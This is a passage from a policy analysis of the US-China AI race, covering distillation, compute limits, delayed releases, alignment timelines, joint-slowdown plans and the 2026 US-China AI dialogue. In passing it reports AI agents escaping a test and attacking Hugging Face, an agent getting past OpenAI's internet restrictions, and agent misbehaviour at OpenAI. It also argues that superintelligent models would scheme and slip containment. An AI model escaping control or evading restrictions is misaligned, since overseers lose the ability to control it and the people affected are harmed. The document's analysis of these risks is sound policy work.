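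Stopping distillation would probably affect some Chinese developers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that start-ups depend on it most, because big technology companies can train on data from their other businesses. It adds that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of it, so companies with plenty of data still seem tempted to distill. Even so, stopping distillation would probably hurt Alibaba and ByteDance less than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the national lead depends on whichever Chinese developer is best.

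Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to protect their models by hiding the models' full reasoning and looking for signs of large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers it asked to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects distillers to adapt. ChinaTalk thinks the protection is weaker for coding, where Chinese developers appear to have copied most and where advances do most to speed up AI research.

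The first effects may already be visible. Tom's Hardware relays reports that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning and that Zhipu has postponed releases, though Zhipu's trouble seems to come from a shortage of chips. Chinese regulators are unlikely to help curb distillation. When American officials raised it in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they might act against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also describes distillation as a widely accepted industry practice.

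If protection stopped Chinese developers from copying American models, they would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them. This would be worthwhile if American developers stopped completely, since China would need 13 or 14 months to catch up instead of seven. In the longer run, it could backfire. Zhang wants ByteDance to become self-sufficient because he thinks imitators stay second, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower". If losing access to American models pushed other companies to become self-sufficient too, the United States would eventually face competitors that did not depend on its models.

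### Limits on compute compared with delayed releases

In December 2026, ChinaTalk compared two ways the United States might regulate AI. In one, the government limits the inputs to AI development, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI in AI research. In the other, companies develop at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it.

Larsen and Dean's example of a compute cap, which cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, shows roughly how much of the lead the first policy would give up. At 3.25 months per doubling, that 3.4-fold cut would take nearly six months off the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress derives from compute. If distillation still closed half of the remaining gap, the national lead would settle a little below four months. That agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose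 only part of its lead. But a company that starts with only 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute would have almost no advantage left in research compute if the rival devoted 64 percent of its own to research. The lead is therefore much more likely to survive if the Institute's ratio is right.

Delaying American releases may preserve the lead, because Chinese developers learn from released models through distillation and similar methods. If these methods are worth about six months to them and American companies hold back each model for six months longer, they lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might widen. On the Institute's figures, it could not exceed 13 or 14 months, because Chinese developers could get that close with their own compute.

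At first, Chinese companies would keep releasing better models while American ones released nothing, so the gap on public tests might shrink from seven months to one even though the real lead had not changed. An official who relied on those tests might end the delays just before they began to slow Chinese progress.

Delaying releases gives less time for safety than limiting compute, because the developer can train its next model while it waits. A longer wait before release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped from a test. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two policies. Limits on compute would then slow the development of the most capable models, and delayed releases would reduce how much Chinese developers caught up.

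American companies would lose some revenue under either policy. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese competitors, who are still small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Whether compute is the real lead

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its main advantage is compute, where he says it has a multiyear lead. He calls the shorter lead in research "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing or distilling models. In his version of pacing, companies keep selling and using AI, so they would keep their chips and use more of them for other work.

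The United States could use its chips to regain a lost lead. If a leading American company has 3.5 times its rival's compute and can therefore do research 1.9 times as fast, it could let its lead fall to zero and then regain a seven-month lead in about eight months. If it instead devoted only twice its rival's compute to research and used the rest for safety and security, by the same relation it would work about 1.4 times as fast as its rival and would need about 16 months.

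The record since 2023 counts against this argument. A country that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival would add almost eleven months to its lead every year, but the American lead has stayed between about four and eight months since mid-2024. The most likely explanation is drafting, which passes American advances on to China. If so, the United States could not count on rebuilding a lead it had used up unless its companies first protected their work. Parrack partly accepts this, saying that companies are not on track to withstand theft by a government and that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

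He also argues that the United States would keep an advantage even if Chinese models became equally good, because it could run about nine times as many copies. It could, for example, assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and American companies matched it, he estimates that the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for running models as China. That figure is correct if only one American company matched China, but if four did, it would be 14 times, which hardly changes the argument.

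Heim made a similar case in 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Epoch AI's measurements do not support his forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but his point about total compute does not depend on it. An advantage in numbers helps most when both sides' models are about equally good. It helps less against a much better model, and not at all if the danger is the country's own AI escaping control.

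Parrack also suggests that pacing might slow a company only slightly or not at all. By his account, setbacks in 2026 delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that paced itself might avoid such setbacks. This is plausible, though nobody has compared a paced developer with an unpaced one. If he is right, pacing would not delay dangerous models by much, and its benefit would be to leave companies better prepared for them.

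### If controls fail or the lead slips away

A slowdown that relies on an advantage in compute is safe only while export controls protect that advantage. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If China doubled its compute while American research slowed, the compute ratio between leading American and Chinese companies would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the United States would lose about three months of its lead.

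That would shorten a slowdown considerably, but the government would have some warning. Chips have to be made, shipped and installed, and officials can count at least some of them on the way. Officials can also correct a lapse in export controls. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. If American companies had slowed down by moving chips from research to serving customers, they could move those chips back. The larger danger is still that Congress would be slow to repeal a law requiring the slowdown.

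The United States could also lose the benefit of its lead by misjudging its size. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. Later measurements put the gap at six to seven months. If this had happened during a slowdown, the government would have had to decide within weeks whether to believe the headlines or wait for better tests.

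It could allow for such errors by stopping early. If American companies returned to full speed once the gap fell to three months, a full stop would last four months and half speed would last eight, even if Chinese developers did not slow at all. An error of a few weeks in measuring the gap does less harm at half speed, because the gap then closes by only half a month each month.

If China did get ahead, the United States could use its larger supply of chips to try to retake the lead. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 times the speed applies to developers with equally capable models. Once AI does most of the research, a Chinese company with a better model might make up for having fewer chips. The chip advantage is therefore least reliable for winning back a lost lead late in the race, when the case for using up the lead is strongest.

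## Whether a lead of months is long enough

People who want AI development to be safer propose delays ranging from a few days to ten years or more. A seven-month national lead easily covers the shortest of these delays but falls far short of the longest.

### What the first safety laws would cost

Opponents of American AI safety laws often warn that such laws would make America lose the AI race to China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much of the American lead the laws then under discussion would use up. These laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill) would mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

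He started with the cost of testing. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes testing at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the cost about tenfold, to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the rules he thought campaigners would seek next, outside audits and checks on where chips are. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent cost reduces that advantage to

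10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a 2 percent cost would shorten the lead by three to six days. The loss would be the same if the United States had only 3.5 times China's compute, because a 2 percent cost reduces any ratio by the same fraction. If the cost were ten times his estimate, the loss would be one to two months.

For comparison, Alexander cites Institute for Progress estimates of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington also let Nvidia sell China advanced chips. By the same conversion, a fall from 10 times to twice would shorten the American lead by at least eight months if it lasted long enough to change each country's total. Alexander therefore finds it odd that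 some people who most fear safety laws also support chip sales.

His calculation is convincing for the laws it covers, but those laws require companies to disclose and test, not to slow down. He set aside proposals for a pause because most of their supporters want China to pause too. The pacing rules proposed in 2026 would use up months of the lead rather than days.

### How hard is alignment?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the delay of a year or two he hopes for could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it for alignment. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when studying the alignment of models would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. The models of 2026 can do both, so researchers can learn from them.

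By November, Amodei was writing that "with the right choices" people could make the risks very small. He thinks the danger depends mostly on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". Mowshowitz agrees that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

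The AI Futures Project thinks the problem is much harder. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research.

Scott Alexander gives some reasons for this pessimism in Astral Codex Ten. As models approach superintelligence, they will act more independently and scheme more coherently. They will also have options they never had in training, and may apply what they learned there in strange ways. A method that works on today's models could therefore fail on much more capable ones. Developers can keep a model of roughly human ability in a guarded data centre with other AIs watching it, but Alexander does not expect any such arrangement to contain a superintelligence.

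Amodei expects lessons from current models to carry over to dangerous ones, and the AI Futures Project expects that many will not. Nobody can test this directly before the dangerous models exist. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence. They may show that companies were careless, in which case better practice would help a lot. But OpenAI spent part of August hardening its research environments, and an agent still got past the company's internet restrictions in September, so the fixes are at least not quick.

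The two sides also differ in how much risk they would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of safety work halves the risk of an AI takeover. Two years would reduce the 75 percent risk in the Project's example of a full-speed race to 19 percent, but getting it below 1 percent would take more than six years. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10 percent would expect it to fall to 2.5 percent in two years and might reasonably stop there.

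| Proposal | Delay | Could a seven-month lead cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing laws, as priced by Alexander | 3 to 6 days | Yes |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | Yes |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | No |
| *AI 2040*'s Plan A | About 10 years | No |

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a twelve-month lead would cover only the shorter of the two delays he hopes for, and the United States would have no lead left when that delay ended.

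### Plan A: slow down together

*AI 2040* is an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is Plan A, the course the Project recommends.

In the arrangement Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. All the chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither government has to trust the other.

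AI companies continue to train and sell models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says this work takes about ten years, although the scenario's dates leave only about five before people start handing authority to aligned AI around 2040. Either way, the Project expects even billions of brilliant AI researchers to need years.

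Plan A also gives reasons not to go too slowly. The agreement could collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better chips and methods will eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model, and then inspectors would have too many places to search. The Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the other 1.5 percent.

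The tracing estimate looks optimistic for China. Only 1.5 percent of China's chips would go untraced, the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought in is nearly ten times that, and sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Inspectors would have to find nearly all of those by other means, such as looking for large data centres. If they missed a tenth of China's chips, a secret project would have nearly seven times as much compute as the plan allows for, and the safe period would probably be much shorter.

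Politics may be a bigger obstacle. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that it assumes American leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028. The commenter also thought that a government that accepted this view would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

### Plan B: slow China down

The Project's fallback, Plan B, is for the United States to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Lifland would turn to it only if negotiations failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless.

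Slowing China can provide more time than the lead itself. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which American developers are twelve months of full-speed work from a dangerous model and China is seven months behind them. The last column uses Parrack's relation between compute and research speed and leaves out everything else that might slow China.

| Chinese speed | China reaches the dangerous level (month) | Delay available to the United States (months) | Compute China would have to lose |
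|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | 7 | None |
| Three-quarters | 25 | 13 | 43% |
| Half | 38 | 26 | 74% |
| One-quarter | 76 | 64 | 93% |

To gain the year that Amodei hopes for, the United States would have to cut off nearly all the chips that China is thought to rent or smuggle, which make up about 46 percent of its compute. To gain five years, it would have to cut China's compute by more than nine-tenths. Smaller cuts may be enough, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy. But China could respond by building its own chips faster, and a longer delay would give it more time to do so.

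Plan A is therefore better if many years are needed, because no plausible version of Plan B provides them. Under Plan B, the United States would also have to build dangerous AI once China came close, even if no one knew how to make it safe. Someone who agrees with Amodei about alignment has less reason to prefer Plan A, since a strict Plan B might provide enough time without relying on Chinese cooperation.

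Trying Plan A first could use up the lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China kept going during six months of failed talks, the United States would have perhaps one month of its lead left for Plan B, or seven or eight if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. A pause that lasted until then would exhaust the lead unless China stopped too, with cruder inspections at first.

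Amodei rejects this approach. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Does a lead help in negotiations?

Bessent and Anthropic think a lead helps the United States in talks, while Goldstein and Salib, in their 2025 Lawfare article, think near-equals have more reason to agree. Both views may be partly right, because an agreement needs two willing parties and a lead makes one more willing and the other less.

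Suppose two countries are racing, the winner gets everything, and racing carries some risk of a disaster that ruins both. An agreement would remove that risk and split the benefits equally. The follower would always gain from the agreement, but the leader would gain only if its chance of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, is below one half.

| Risk of disaster from racing | The leader accepts an equal deal if its chance of winning is |
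|---|---|
| 10% | Below 56% |
| 25% | Below 67% |
| Over 50% | Anything |

As Goldstein and Salib point out, a leader that sees little danger in racing will agree to a tie only when the race is close. If it sees great danger, it will agree even with a large lead. The size of the lead may therefore matter less than whether leaders in Washington share the AI Futures Project's beliefs about alignment.

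The deal need not be equal, however. If the leader can keep a share that reflects its chance of winning, some agreement is better for both sides whenever racing is dangerous. A lead then gets the leader better terms, as Bessent and Anthropic say. But a shared limit on capability is hard to divide unequally, and a country that agreed to stay permanently behind would have to trust its rival a great deal.

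China also has to think that the lead matters. Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A partly because China is losing and an enforced tie would suit it. Yet in his earlier post he wrote, mostly from personal conversations, that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. In his account, they are content to stay a year or two behind for a decade while they build up chip production and put AI into factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, a lead in frontier models gives the United States little leverage until something, such as a serious accident, changes their minds.

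The record cannot settle the matter, because nobody has seen how China would negotiate from level terms or from two years behind.

### Chinese reactions to pacing

The Chinese government has endorsed controlling AI's risks but has not offered to slow down. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In late September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also called for the United Nations to play a central role.

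State media and government advisers have been more openly hostile to pacing. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports both remarks, citing the South China Morning Post.

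Amodei's plan gives Chinese officials and developers grounds for suspicion because it pairs the slowdown with limits on China's access to chips, as the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. To Beijing, a joint slowdown in which one side also holds the other back looks much like the containment it already objects to. Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state-media commentary on the dialogue, warns that technological and trade barriers leave less room for cooperation. Chinese officials and developers also want more chips, which gives them a reason of their own to call pacing containment.

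There is less disagreement about what to restrict. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed speed limit is likewise meant to stop AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding. Gong wants companies to report incidents, and has proposed that the US and China agree on what counts as an AI accident. These would be useful starting points for talks, but none would require developers in either country to wait for the other's safety research.

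### What the dialogue has produced

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that Bessent's stated aim then was to keep dangerous models away from "non-state actors". That aim doesn't require either government to slow down.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the US-China AI dialogue during trade talks that ran from September 20 to 23, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "Super Intelligence"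 where Beijing says AI. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November.

On November 10, Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could bring their safety standards closer together. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that their AI dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

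UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session would be on November 27. It is unclear whether it took place. In December, Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have met on the subject at the November summit in Shenzhen.

| Promise | What was public by early December |
|---|---|
| A second round of talks in November | A planned date, November 27, but no clear sign that the talks took place |
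| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreement to create it, but not who would staff it or what would trigger an alert |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's statement that he expected it |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's announcement, without details |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the gaps in the incident channel. A channel without agreed thresholds could still be useful in an emergency, but each government would decide for itself whether an incident was worth reporting.

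The military understanding is the most specific result. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Even if both countries honour it, it restricts only how they use AI, not how fast they develop it.

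The "joint guardrails" Trump announced on November 20 could cover the pace of development. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he had previously opposed regulation for fear of helping China. But when NBC asked him the day before the announcement what minimum limits he and Xi had in mind, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. On the day of the announcement, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents have another chance to settle the details in December, at the US-hosted G20 summit in Miami.
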